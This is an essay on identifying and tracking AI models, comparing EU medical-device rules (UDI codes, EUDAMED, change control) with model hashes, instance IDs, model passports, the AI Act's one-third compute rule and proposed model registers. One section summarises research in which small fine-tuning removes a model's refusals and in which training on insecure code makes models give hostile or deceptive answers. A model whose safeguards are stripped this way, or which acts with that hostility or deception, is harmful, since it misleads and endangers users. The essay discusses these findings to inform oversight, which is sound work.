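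In June 2025, OpenAI put a new snapshot of o4-mini into ChatGPT, intended to improve the length of its answers. Within a week its monitoring tools detected more flagged content, and OpenAI restored the old snapshot. An investigator following up a report of a bad answer from "o4-mini" that week would need OpenAI's internal logs to tell which snapshot had produced it.

One partial remedy is the "system fingerprint" that, according to Microsoft's API documentation, comes with each response. Customers can monitor it for changes in the systems behind the model, so the sepsis company could use it to detect a change but not to explain it. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, describes a fuller remedy, in which the name that customers call is only an address and the model is identified by a manifest, a structured record stored alongside the weights. Each stage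 of the work adds an entry to the manifest as soon as it finishes. The address can stay the same for years while the manifest shows exactly which weights are behind it.

### Assigned numbers and hashes

A UDI is an assigned number. A pump's number, such as 09506000134352, isn't derived from the pump's properties, and a reader needs a database to learn anything about the pump from it. The system depends on the manufacturer attaching the right label. Model names work the same way, so a server can return one model's name with another model's answer.

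A hash, by contrast, is a short code that a program computes from the entire contents of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code has 64 characters however large the file is. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The chance that two given files will share a hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If a developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded a file can check whether it is that model, even if somebody has renamed it. API customers can't do this because they never have the file.

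The precision of a hash is also a weakness, because changing one weight out of 70 billion produces an entirely new hash, and so does compressing the model. Even saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash, although the model behaves exactly as before, so a standard would have to specify the format and the order of the weights.

Adapters cause the reverse problem, because they leave the original file unchanged. Its hash still matches the developer's, but the model and adapter together may behave very differently. A reliable record would also need the adapter's hash.

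A hash can't show that one model descends from another, because a model and its fine-tuned descendant have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) rules out hashes for tracing ancestry after the fact for this reason, and notes that written records require an honest distributor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) separates the question "What model is this?" from the question of what people have changed since its release. A hash can identify the model if nobody has altered the file and the original hash is on record. For the second question, researchers use fingerprints, which are traits that survive many kinds of change but give a less certain answer.

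Developers can still use hashes to record a model's ancestry as they build it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on managing AI systems, describes a method called HvCoSS that computes separate hashes for the portions of the dataset, the preparation scripts, the training settings and the weights. It then hashes those hashes together until one remains. If somebody later swaps a single training file, that file's hash changes and so does the final hash. The method stores the final hash in a ledger that nobody can edit without detection.

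A descendant's record could include its parent's code in the same way, creating a chain. But a record that omits the parent is still valid, and no mathematical check will reveal the gap. Such gaps are common today. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on the Hugging Face Hub, a large public site for sharing models, have no documented parentage.

### Identifying the instance

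A model hash also doesn't identify a running instance, because agents running the same release can share it. Each agent therefore needs its own identifier. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes identities for AI agents that include a model hash and a version tag. If a regulator has approved only version 2.1 for a financial task, an agent whose record lists 3.0-beta is breaking the rules. Checking the version this way works only if the record matches what the agent is running.

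*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) centres its proposal on the instance. It defines an instance as a context window (the text the model is currently working from) together with the user who started it, which in practice is roughly one chat session. The proposal follows the example of an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance history.

The basic identifier has two parts, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Every instance of a system shares the first part, which should change whenever the underlying model does. The second part identifies a single instance. The ID also contains attributes or links to them. The suggested starting attributes are the system's documentation, a database of its incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

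Running out of numbers wouldn't be a problem. Suppose companies gave random 128-bit codes to 10 billion conversations a day for a century. The chance of even one duplicate would be about one in five billion. The difficult cases concern when a new ID is necessary:

- If a user reloads a saved conversation, Chan and colleagues would keep the old ID, because past incidents may still be relevant.
- If the user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to the original.
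- If someone combines several instances into one system, the combination gets a new ID linked to its parts.
- A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier, linked to that of the original.

The proposal's most detailed example is a telephone scam. A user starts an agent, which creates several others, perhaps through different AI companies, and directs them to call victims. The telephone company receives each agent's ID and stores it with the call record. When victims complain, police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The proposal concedes that IP addresses might lead to the same person, though more slowly, and that scammers could run a model themselves and send no ID, unless the telephone company refused calls without one.

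An ID is little use if anyone can fake it. An attacker could alter it in transit, forge one in a company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance, much as a counterfeiter might put a real pump's label on a copy. Chan and colleagues suggest encrypted connections to prevent alteration, digital signatures to prevent forgery, and existing methods for binding records to AI outputs to prevent a genuine ID from being attached to the wrong instance. None of these would ensure that the information is correct. Chan and colleagues point out that by April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, the document describing the model and its tests. A genuine ID linking to that card would have led to outdated information.

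A code for every conversation also creates a privacy risk that a pump's serial number doesn't. Companies could record an ID wherever it appeared and build a profile of the user, as they do with web cookies. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people, and would still let systems without IDs use services. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) develops the idea for agents and adds that thieves could steal IDs. The proposed limits are sensible, but Chan and colleagues leave models that people run on their own machines to future work, and these are what most worry regulators of open models.

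### A passport for how a model was made

The other detailed proposal comes from medical AI and focuses on a model's history. *AI Model Passport* (Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a machine-readable record that acts as a model's digital identity, and compares it to the EU's digital product passport, a similar record for physical goods.

The AIPassport team objects to existing documentation because people usually fill it in by hand after finishing the model. Its software collects most of the information while developers work. It connects four common tools. Git tracks versions of the code, DVC tracks versions of the data, MLflow logs the settings and test results of training runs, and MINIO stores the files. The developers describe each stage in a configuration file, and AIPassport records its inputs and outputs. They still have to write some entries themselves, including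 the model's purpose, its risks and any ethical concerns.

The trial took place in ProCAncer-I, an EU project with more than 14,300 patient cases and 9.5 million MRI images related to prostate cancer. The researchers used the passport for a model that outlines suspicious areas in scans. For a single patient, the record shows which organisation supplied the data, which software removed the patient's name, and when the case entered the database. It also shows that an expert marked up one series of images with an AI tool. That tool can have its own passport, so the new model's record leads back to an older model that helped prepare its data. Few documents for frontier models offer anything comparable, even though their developers increasingly use one model to produce training material for another.

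The passport deliberately keeps details only of the model the developers finally select, because storing every training run would be too burdensome. The AI Act leaves the same gap for intermediate snapshots. Monitoring of the model in use was still only planned, and only project members could get the software, although the paper describes it as open source. The trial also had an easier task than a frontier developer would, because each scan came from a known hospital and procedure, whereas much of a language model's text comes from web pages with no reliable record of who wrote them.

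### How the levels could fit together

Chan and colleagues identify conversations, and Kalokyri and colleagues document how a model came about. Neither gives the deployed configuration a code of its own, though it is where many of the unannounced changes at OpenAI took place. A joint record is easy enough to imagine, although neither group proposes one. For a single sepsis warning, it might contain:

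- a family code that leads to the developer's documentation;
- an assigned number for the snapshot, with a hash of its weights;
- a hash of the configuration, covering the system prompt, tools, filters and settings;
- a random code for the instance.

Many chatbots put today's date in the system prompt, so a simple hash of the configuration would change every day. Companies would have to hash the fixed text and record the variable parts separately. They might also want one code for a group of configurations, as manufacturers have for CT scanners, but they would first have to show that the differences within the group don't affect safety.

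Two companies would have to write this record, because the American developer knows the snapshot and the German company knows the prompt and the hospital. Under the MDR, only the manufacturer may put a UDI on a device, but Annex VI requires a manufacturer that relabels another's device as its own to keep a record of the original UDI. For AI, the same rule would require a company that sells a chatbot under its own brand to keep a record of the underlying model's identifier.

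## When a change makes a new device or a new model

A code for a snapshot or a configuration is useful only if it changes when the product does. Software companies change their products constantly after release, so someone has to decide which changes create something new. Under EU device law, that depends on how the change affects the device. For general-purpose AI models, the Commission looks first at who made the change and then at how much compute it took. The same update can therefore count as creating a new device but not a new model.

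### The device rule, change by change

When the German company updates its sepsis software, it has to work out which of its codes to replace. It can do this in steps by following the MDCG guidance on software, which interprets Annex VI of the MDR.

A change to the software's intended purpose, risk class or essential design can require a new Basic UDI-DI, which identifies the device family. A new Basic UDI-DI always requires a new UDI-DI, because each UDI-DI belongs to exactly one family.

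If the family stays the same, the company considers whether the change affects the software's original performance, its safety or the interpretation of data. Any change that does requires a new UDI-DI. These changes include new or modified algorithms, database structures, operating platforms, architecture and user interfaces, and new ways of exchanging data with other programs. A new trade name, model number, critical warning, contra-indication or interface language also requires a new UDI-DI.

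Any other change is a minor revision, which needs only a new UDI-PI. MDCG's examples include bug fixes, security patches, efficiency gains and usability improvements unrelated to safety.

| Change to the sepsis software | New code |
|---|---|
| Closing a security hole | UDI-PI |
| Making the program run faster | UDI-PI |
| Offering the screens in Polish | UDI-DI |
| Warning at a lower level of risk | UDI-DI |
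| Replacing the underlying language model | UDI-DI |
| Extending the product from adults to newborns | Basic UDI-DI and UDI-DI |

The Polish version needs a new UDI-DI even though it treats every patient exactly as before. In general, a device needs a new UDI-DI when a change, even a harmless one, could lead people to misidentify the device or make its traceability ambiguous.

Some changes fit two categories. Suppose a bug made the software ignore temperatures recorded in Fahrenheit. Repairing it is a bug fix, but it also changes which patients trigger a warning. The effect on performance should decide the category, so the company should assign a new UDI-DI. The word "original" also helps catch gradual declines. If each of ten releases lowers the share of sepsis cases detected by 0.3 percentage points, each change looks minor, but the tenth release is 3 points worse than the original.

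The manufacturer makes these decisions itself, and the guidance isn't legally binding. A company that wants to avoid new database entries has a reason to call a change minor, and outsiders may not find out until an audit or an accident.

### Permission is a separate question

A new code doesn't always require a new approval. For the highest-risk devices, a notified body assesses each technical file, and Annex IX of the MDR requires the manufacturer to get that body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or its conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the notified body examines only a sample of files, but manufacturers must tell it about planned substantial changes to their quality system or to the range of devices the system covers.

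The two tests can give opposite results. Adding a Polish interface needs a new UDI-DI but probably no approval. Moving heart valve production to another factory may need approval, but the UDI rules would not require a new UDI-DI.

Crawford and Loh explain in *Europe legislates more formal notified body processes and timelines part 2* (2026) that a new EU regulation gives notified bodies 30 days to either approve a planned substantial change or decide that it needs further assessment. OpenAI replaced its May 2026 `chat-latest` snapshot after 27 days. If the sepsis company had built its product on that name, it could have lost the snapshot before the notified body replied.

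### Approving changes in advance

A change control plan lets a manufacturer have later changes to a device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise such plans, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

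A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For the robotic arm that draws blood, the manufacturer would state in the description that it intends to retrain the vein-finding network on images from new clinics. The protocol would set out how the manufacturer will collect the images, retrain the network, test the result and release the update. It might require 98% accuracy overall and in each group of patients, measured on images not used in training. The impact assessment would cover risks, such as the network improving on adults but getting worse on children.

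If the retrained network passes and the device keeps its intended use, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The normal rules apply if the network fails or the manufacturer wants to do something the plan doesn't cover. Even with advance approval, separate US rules require a new device identifier for every new version or model.

The MDR does not provide for such plans. The AI Act does for high-risk AI systems, where changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025), published in December of that year, would add change control plans to device law. Notified bodies would have to sort changes into three groups:

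- changes the manufacturer can make without telling the notified body
- changes it must report but can make without approval
- changes that need approval first

Where appropriate, the notified body and manufacturer would also agree on a change control plan. Other parts of the proposal would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and put some software in a lower risk class. The Commission expects the proposal as a whole to save more than €3 billion a year.

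MedTech Europe (2026) supports the streamlined change control but wants amendments elsewhere. National governments are also broadly in favour, though the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), notes that several delegations were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. Several delegations also supported limiting the AI Act's application to medical devices, which would leave device law as the main source of rules on changing them. Ministers then passed the file to the Irish Presidency (Paquiry, *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*).

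Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament had aimed to vote in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that it would vote in December. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a common text before it can become law.

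Such a plan could help the sepsis company change models. In it, the company could commit to running the old and new snapshots on the same 5,000 past cases, and to switching only if the new one detects at least as many sepsis cases with no more than 5% extra false alarms. The American developer would have to announce each replacement in advance and keep both snapshots available during the comparison.

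A frontier developer would find it harder to write such a plan for the model itself. The vein finder performs one task, and a single accuracy figure covers most of what matters about it. A developer might promise that no new snapshot will give more help with cyberattacks than the one it originally assessed. That promise could work for maintenance releases but would fail for upgrades, because developers often release them to make the model better at programming, which may also make it more capable of helping with cyberattacks.

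### Why a provider's own updates never make a new model

The rule for AI models comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general capabilities. All later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

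The European Commission chose this broad reading because developers work in overlapping steps, such as distillation, compression and merging, that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. In device law, the closest equivalent to the Commission's "model" is a device family. Members of this family share a pre-training run, which provides a technical criterion that brand names lack.

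This helps anyone investigating a model. The provider must keep one set of documentation up to date for the model's whole life, so the record of its development should be in one place. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess those risks continuously, and they can't escape earlier findings by renaming an updated model. The lifecycle also starts before the model can harm a customer, which gives the regulator a reason to examine training as well as the finished product.

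The guidelines treat a raw pre-trained model and the version on sale as two stages of one model. The raw model will continue almost any text, including instructions for making a weapon, while the version on sale may refuse. Unless the provider's documentation separates its versions carefully, a description of "the model" may not accurately describe either one.

The broad definition also affects deadlines. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. If a provider released a model in July 2025 and retrained it heavily a year later, the retrained version would still have the 2027 deadline. By contrast, a significant design change ends the grace period for high-risk AI systems.

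It is not entirely clear when a distilled model belongs to the same family as the larger model it learned from. A small model that starts from the larger one's weights seems to belong to the same lifecycle, but one with its own large pre-training run looks like a new model, even if it also learned from the larger one's answers. The guidelines mention distillation as part of the difficulty but do not work through either case.

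### The one-third rule for everyone else

Different rules apply when another company makes the change. This downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

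Take an original model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A third of that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. Now let another company fine-tune the model, which has 4 × 10¹¹ weights, on 10⁸ tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. That is about 75 million English words, or several hundred novels. With the usual approximation of 6 operations per weight and token, the fine-tuning takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations,

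which is about 70,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the company would have to train on roughly 7 trillion tokens.

In one of its examples, the European Commission assumes a chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half its capacity. At that rate, 64 such chips would finish the fine-tuning in about two hours but would need nearly 17 years to reach the threshold.

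Many modifiers won't know how much computing the original model took, and providers aren't required to tell downstream companies. If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate the figure, a fixed threshold applies instead. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. In the example, the fixed threshold would be a fifth of the normal one, but still about 14,000 times the computing used for the fine-tuning.

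The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model because fine-tuning on the same amount of text takes more computing in a larger model. A fixed threshold would therefore have treated the same modification differently in models of different sizes.

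If a modifier crosses the threshold and the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

It is not entirely clear how firm the one-third rule is. The guidelines treat it as an indication of significant change, so a small modification with a large effect could in principle still make someone a provider. The European Commission's FAQ states more categorically that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third. Neither text is legally binding. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but the FAQ still contained the one-third rule in April 2026.

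### What a small amount of training can change

The threshold is based on the reasonable expectation that a large modification will change a model significantly, but a small modification may do so too.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could make a commercial model comply with requests it had previously refused (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, but by less. Jan Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of insecure code sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

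The two studies show that the amount of computing used to fine-tune a model is a poor guide to how much its safety behaviour changes. A company could remove most of a frontier model's refusals using tens of thousands of times less computing than the threshold, and it would not count as a provider under the indicative criterion. However, both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may be more resistant. Plenty of fine-tuning is harmless, such as teaching a model a law firm's letter format.

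Rewriting a system prompt, removing a safety filter or connecting the model to a payment system takes no training, so none of these changes can reach the threshold. Under device law, similar changes to medical software would count as significant if they affected its safety or performance.

Merging two models by averaging their weights takes minutes, but the European Commission includes the compute used to train any weights a developer combined when it calculates a model's total training compute. Its guidelines don't say whether this also applies to someone who modifies a model. If it does, a hobbyist who merges two large models on an ordinary server could cross the threshold. Otherwise, a merge would count as almost no modification, even if the resulting model behaved very differently.

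### Ten months of updates under the device rule

The table applies the device rule to changes in OpenAI's products from January to October 2026. It covers only the changes mentioned in the previous section, which come from OpenAI's published notes, so it leaves out many other releases. Deciding which code each change needs takes judgement, because lawmakers wrote the rule for medical software.

| Change at OpenAI in 2026 | Codes under the device rule |
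|---|---|
| More conversational system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant | 1 UDI-DI, or 1 UDI-PI if only the tone changed |
| Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1 UDI-DI |
| "Extended" thinking restored | 1 UDI-DI |
| Four successive `chat-latest` snapshots | 4 UDI-DIs |
| Release of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 2 UDI-DIs |
| Image bug fixed in both models | 2 UDI-DIs, or 2 UDI-PIs if it counts as minor |

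That makes 11 new codes. All of them are UDI-DIs on a strict reading, while a lenient reading makes three of them UDI-PIs. The image fix probably needs a new UDI-DI, since OpenAI advised customers to repeat their evaluations.

There would be far fewer models under the Commission's rule. If the GPT-5.2 models came from one pre-training run and everything else in the table came from another, there would be two. An investigator who knew only which of the two had given a patient a bad answer in late January couldn't tell whether the shortened thinking time had caused it.

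Eleven codes in ten months would be no burden for OpenAI, which already keeps dated notes of most of these changes. OpenAI replaced `chat-latest` three times in 132 days, a pace of about eight times a year. But the number of codes would grow quickly among OpenAI's customers. A business that edits its system prompt every week would need 52 codes a year if each edit affected performance, plus another whenever the underlying model changed.

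Testing would cost much more than assigning a new code. If every new code also required months of validation, developers would release fewer updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults. Device law avoids some of this problem by separating the decision about a new code from the decision about a new approval.

### Computing, behaviour or purpose

The amount of computing used to modify a model is the most convenient trigger for treating the result as a new model. A modifier can estimate it before starting work, using two numbers it normally knows, and a regulator can check the estimate against records of chip use. A computing threshold also spares the many small businesses that fine-tune models for routine tasks. The European Commission calls training computing an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and allows estimates to be off by 30%. That margin matters little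 because most fine-tuning falls so far below the threshold. A more serious weakness is that computing measures the effort put into a change rather than the model's behaviour, which is what the people affected by it care about.

In the same guidelines, the European Commission cites a more direct test from the Blue Guide, the EU's general handbook on product rules. Important changes meant to modify a product's "original performance, purpose or type" can make it a new product, which closely resembles the device rule. The AI Act has a similar test for high-risk AI systems, under which an unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. California also refers to "substantially modified" frontier models without tying the phrase to a share of the original computing power.

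For safety, a change in behaviour is the best trigger for treating a snapshot as a new model, but somebody has to measure it. Suppose a developer sends the same 1,000 dangerous requests to the old and new snapshots, and the old one refuses 980 while the new one refuses 970. Two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time by chance. With 10,000 requests and the same refusal rates, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

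A general-purpose model also needs many such tests. If a developer ran 100 independent comparisons and treated any difference with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a change, about five comparisons would wrongly show a change in an unchanged model. The sepsis company has an easier task because its software has one main function. For a frontier model, the regulator or developer would have to choose in advance which behaviours matter and how large a change counts, and any behaviour they left out could change without triggering the rule.

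A declared purpose is easy to check and connects a change to the people it may affect. When the sepsis company extends its product to newborns, the danger comes from using it on new patients, and the software may not have changed. The same is true when a business starts selling a general chatbot for diagnosis. Purpose is a poor test for the underlying model, because a provider that has declared "a variety of language tasks" will rarely have to declare anything new. Someone who removes a model's refusals in order to misuse it is also unlikely to declare that purpose.

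No single trigger can serve every purpose, and device law has separate tests for a new family, a new version and a new approval. The Commission's guidelines on AI models have only one main test for modifiers. A modifier who meets it becomes responsible for the documentation, the copyright policy and, for some models, the risk assessments all at once. Because one test triggers so many obligations, the Commission had good reason to set the threshold high.

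A lower threshold for issuing new codes would be practical if that decision were separate from decisions about testing and provider duties. Every change to a model's weights or configuration could automatically get a new code, since a program can compute a hash without anyone judging whether the change is important. A change in behaviour or purpose could trigger new tests, and the one-third rule could continue to determine who takes on a provider's full duties. This suggestion comes from comparing the two laws, and the Commission's guidelines do not propose it.

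The main difficulty with a chain of codes is downstream modifiers. A provider could add the codes to the model documentation it already has to keep, but a company that fine-tunes a model for two hours isn't a provider under the one-third rule, so that duty doesn't apply to it. Unless another law, such as the MDR, covers its product, the chain would stop at the first small modification.

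## Public registers of devices and of models

The EU built the EUDAMED database so that a nurse, for example, can look up the code on a pacemaker. Since 28 May 2026, manufacturers have had to enter each new device there before selling it. Frontier models have no equivalent. The AI Act provides for a list of the riskiest models, China makes AI services display a filing number, and researchers have proposed a fuller register, but none of these would let a member of the public identify an exact snapshot from a model's name.

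### How a code becomes a record

The manufacturer of a new pacemaker first registers itself by entering its name and contact details, which a national authority checks before issuing a single registration number. The European Union's regulation requires the company to update these details within a week of any change, and to confirm them one year after registering and every second year after that.

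Next, the manufacturer assigns a Basic UDI-DI to the device family and applies to a notified body. If the notified body approves the pacemaker, it puts the Basic UDI-DI on the certificate and confirms the certificate details in EUDAMED. The manufacturer then enters the data for each version it plans to sell. An importer adds its own details and has two weeks after its first sale to check that the manufacturer is in EUDAMED.

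The codes link the modules. The registration number connects a company to its devices, and the Basic UDI-DI connects those devices to their certificates.

Anyone can search the company and device data in EUDAMED for free. For implants and other class III devices, the public can also read a summary of safety and clinical performance, which the notified body checks and uploads. The summary, which must be clear to patients where relevant, covers the device's purpose, clinical evidence, remaining risks and differences from earlier generations. National authorities and the Commission can see everything in EUDAMED. The module they use to coordinate market surveillance is closed to the public, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU triggers mandatory Eudamed use for diagnostics and medtech from May 2026* (2025).

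By law, the UDI database excludes batch numbers, serial numbers and commercially confidential information. A nurse can therefore use EUDAMED to find out which version of a pacemaker a patient has, but not whether it came from a bad batch. Companies and hospitals keep those records. Every company in the supply chain must be able to name the businesses and hospitals it supplied, and hospitals must store the UDIs of class III implants.

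### Why it took until 2026

The EU first planned a device databank in 1998, for regulators only. The MDR turned it into a largely public database with six modules (Jaseph, 2024, *Updated EUDAMED roadmap projects mandatory use of some processes*). The original text of the MDR set a target of March 2020 for a working system. The Commission missed that date and a later one, May 2021, and by late 2023 it expected some device and certificate duties to start only in 2029.

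Much of the delay came from a rule that no module could become mandatory until all six were finished. The module for clinical investigations was especially hard to build because it had to connect to the EU's database of drug trials. It delayed the much simpler registers of companies and devices, which had been open for voluntary use since 2020 and 2021. Lawmakers dropped the rule in July 2024. Independent auditors then checked four modules, and the Commission declared them functional in November 2025.

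| Date | What became due |
|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | Registration of companies and new devices, certificates, market surveillance |
| 28 November 2026 | Registration of devices that were already on sale and would stay on sale |
| 28 May 2027 | Entry of certificates issued before the system became mandatory |
| No date yet | Incidents and post-market surveillance; clinical investigations |

The dates come from Osborne Clarke and from *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026), a notice from the Irish regulator, HPRA. BSI, a notified body, reported in December 2025 that the Commission expected to declare the incident module functional in the third quarter of 2026. Use becomes mandatory six months after such a declaration, so it would not have been required before 2027 even on that schedule. Until then, an investigator can look up a device in EUDAMED but has to go to national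 systems for incident reports.

The delay also burdened manufacturers with years of legal uncertainty, parallel structures and extra administration, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A model register could avoid some of these problems by starting with names, versions and owners, and adding test results or incidents later.

### Who checks the entries

The US equivalent, the FDA's Global Unique Device Identification Database (GUDID), is older. Makers of the highest-risk devices have had to submit records to it since 2014. It lists product names, models and versions but, like EUDAMED, not the serial numbers of individual devices. The FDA keeps incident reports in a separate database called MAUDE, so an investigator has to match records between the two.

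Both systems rely mainly on data that manufacturers enter. In EUDAMED, a notified body confirms some of the data for higher-risk devices. But according to QbD Group's *EC Confirms 4 EUDAMED Modules Fully Functional*, a device that needs no action from a notified body appears as soon as the manufacturer registers it. A mistake in the record of a wheelchair could therefore become public immediately.

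Problems with the codes surfaced within weeks of the May deadline. In July 2026 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group called for manufacturers and distributors to use UDI-DIs more consistently (RAPS, *MDCG: Only manufacturers should assign UDI-DIs*). If a distributor makes up its own code for a pump, two records can describe one product, and a search for either will miss part of its history. *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026), from the industry group MedTech Europe, warns that companies have to keep their internal systems, certificates and UDI records consistent.

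In August, the trade group for notified bodies also asked for access to EUDAMED so that its members could concentrate on the riskiest devices, according to RAPS's *Notified bodies call for access to Eudamed*.

Duplicate entries would be a worse problem for models than for devices. One Claude snapshot already has different names on three cloud services, so a register would need a rule that only the developer may assign a model's code.

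### What governments register about models

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. The Commission can therefore hear about a model while it is still in training. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its abilities and number of users.

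The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. It sets no deadline for the first list and doesn't specify the contents. A hospital could learn from a list of names that a model is subject to the stricter rules, but little else. Because the Commission treats all of a provider's later development as part of one model, one entry could cover dozens of snapshots.

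The Act's separate database for high-risk AI systems is closer to EUDAMED. It covers finished systems in listed fields such as recruitment and education. Besides contact details, each entry must give the system's purpose, its instructions for use, and whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it, so *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is a little harsh in calling the database mainly a contact directory. But entries have no dedicated field for the general-purpose model inside the system. If a developer discovered a dangerous fault in one snapshot of a model, a regulator couldn't search the database for the recruitment tools that use that snapshot.

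China connects the product to the register more directly. Under rules announced in 2021, providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion must file their name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. They must then display the filing number prominently, with a link to the public record. Since 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China has also told businesses that build an app on a registered model to display the model's name and number.

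A user of a Chinese chatbot can therefore often find out whose model is behind it, which a European user may not be able to do. But the number identifies only the filing, so it can't show which version of the model gave a particular answer. China designed the system chiefly to manage AI's effect on public opinion, and what the authorities record reflects that.

The United States came close to creating a confidential register of AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and in 2024 officials proposed quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

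### A register for frontier models

*AI Model Registries*, the most detailed proposal, calls for national registers run by governments, with entries due before the public gets access to a model. Developers would not need permission to release a model. Gillian Hadfield, one of the paper's four authors, had earlier joined Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, who also collaborated on this report, in calling for a national register of large models.

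A model would have to be registered if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when running.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations, and either most of its data concerned a dangerous field or tests showed that it made harmful work in one easier. The fields are nuclear, chemical and biological technology, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

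McKernon and colleagues chose the first three numbers to leave out every model released before January 2024 while catching the next generation.

The register entry would name the developer, the model family and each version, and give the release date and current status, including any recall. It would state the number of weights, the training compute and the amount of data, within a margin of 5% or 10%. Developers would also describe the architecture in general terms, the model's main uses, their security measures, the evaluations they have run and how they monitor the model after release. They would check the entry twice a year.

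McKernon and colleagues borrow much of this from other registers. The FDA lets a company register several strengths of one drug together, and they adapt this to model families. They take the division between basic public facts and confidential details from the EU's chemicals register. The main means of enforcement, inspired by banks' duty to verify their customers, would fine businesses that used a model without checking that it was registered. The sepsis company would look up the American developer's model much as an importer checks a device manufacturer in EUDAMED.

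To limit paperwork, a new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the best earlier one by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Otherwise the developer would just add its name, unless the family had become too old. But if each version used 15% more compute than the last, the fifth update would use about twice the compute of the registered model (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01) without triggering a full entry. The twice-yearly check should eventually update the figures. Device law handles gradual change better because it compares each release with the original performance.

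McKernon and colleagues' proposal is also less useful for tracing than its length suggests, because it has no field for a parent model or a hash of the weights. The summary lists the provenance of training data among the contents, but the detailed recommendations cover only types and amounts. An official could learn that a model had trained on text and images, but not that another company's model had generated half of the text. Adding the parent model's identifying code and a hash would take a developer minutes and wouldn't reveal how the model works.

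In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) discuss AI agents that trade and negotiate for people. They point out that nobody can fully specify an agent's goals, just as nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, and ask what legal infrastructure would encourage good behaviour. A company register may be a better precedent than EUDAMED for this purpose. A person cheated by an agent needs to know whom to sue, and McKernon and colleagues explain that registering a company identifies someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf.

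| Register | What triggers an entry | What the public can see | What users see in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUDAMED | Plan to sell a device | Company, versions, certificates, some safety summaries | UDI |
| AI Act list | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | The list | Nothing required |
| EU high-risk database | Use in a listed field | Most entries | Nothing required |
| China's filing system | Possible influence on public opinion | Basic record | Filing number |
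| Proposal by McKernon and colleagues | Compute, data, size or dangerous ability | Whether a model is registered | Optional symbol |

### Does compute pick out the right models?

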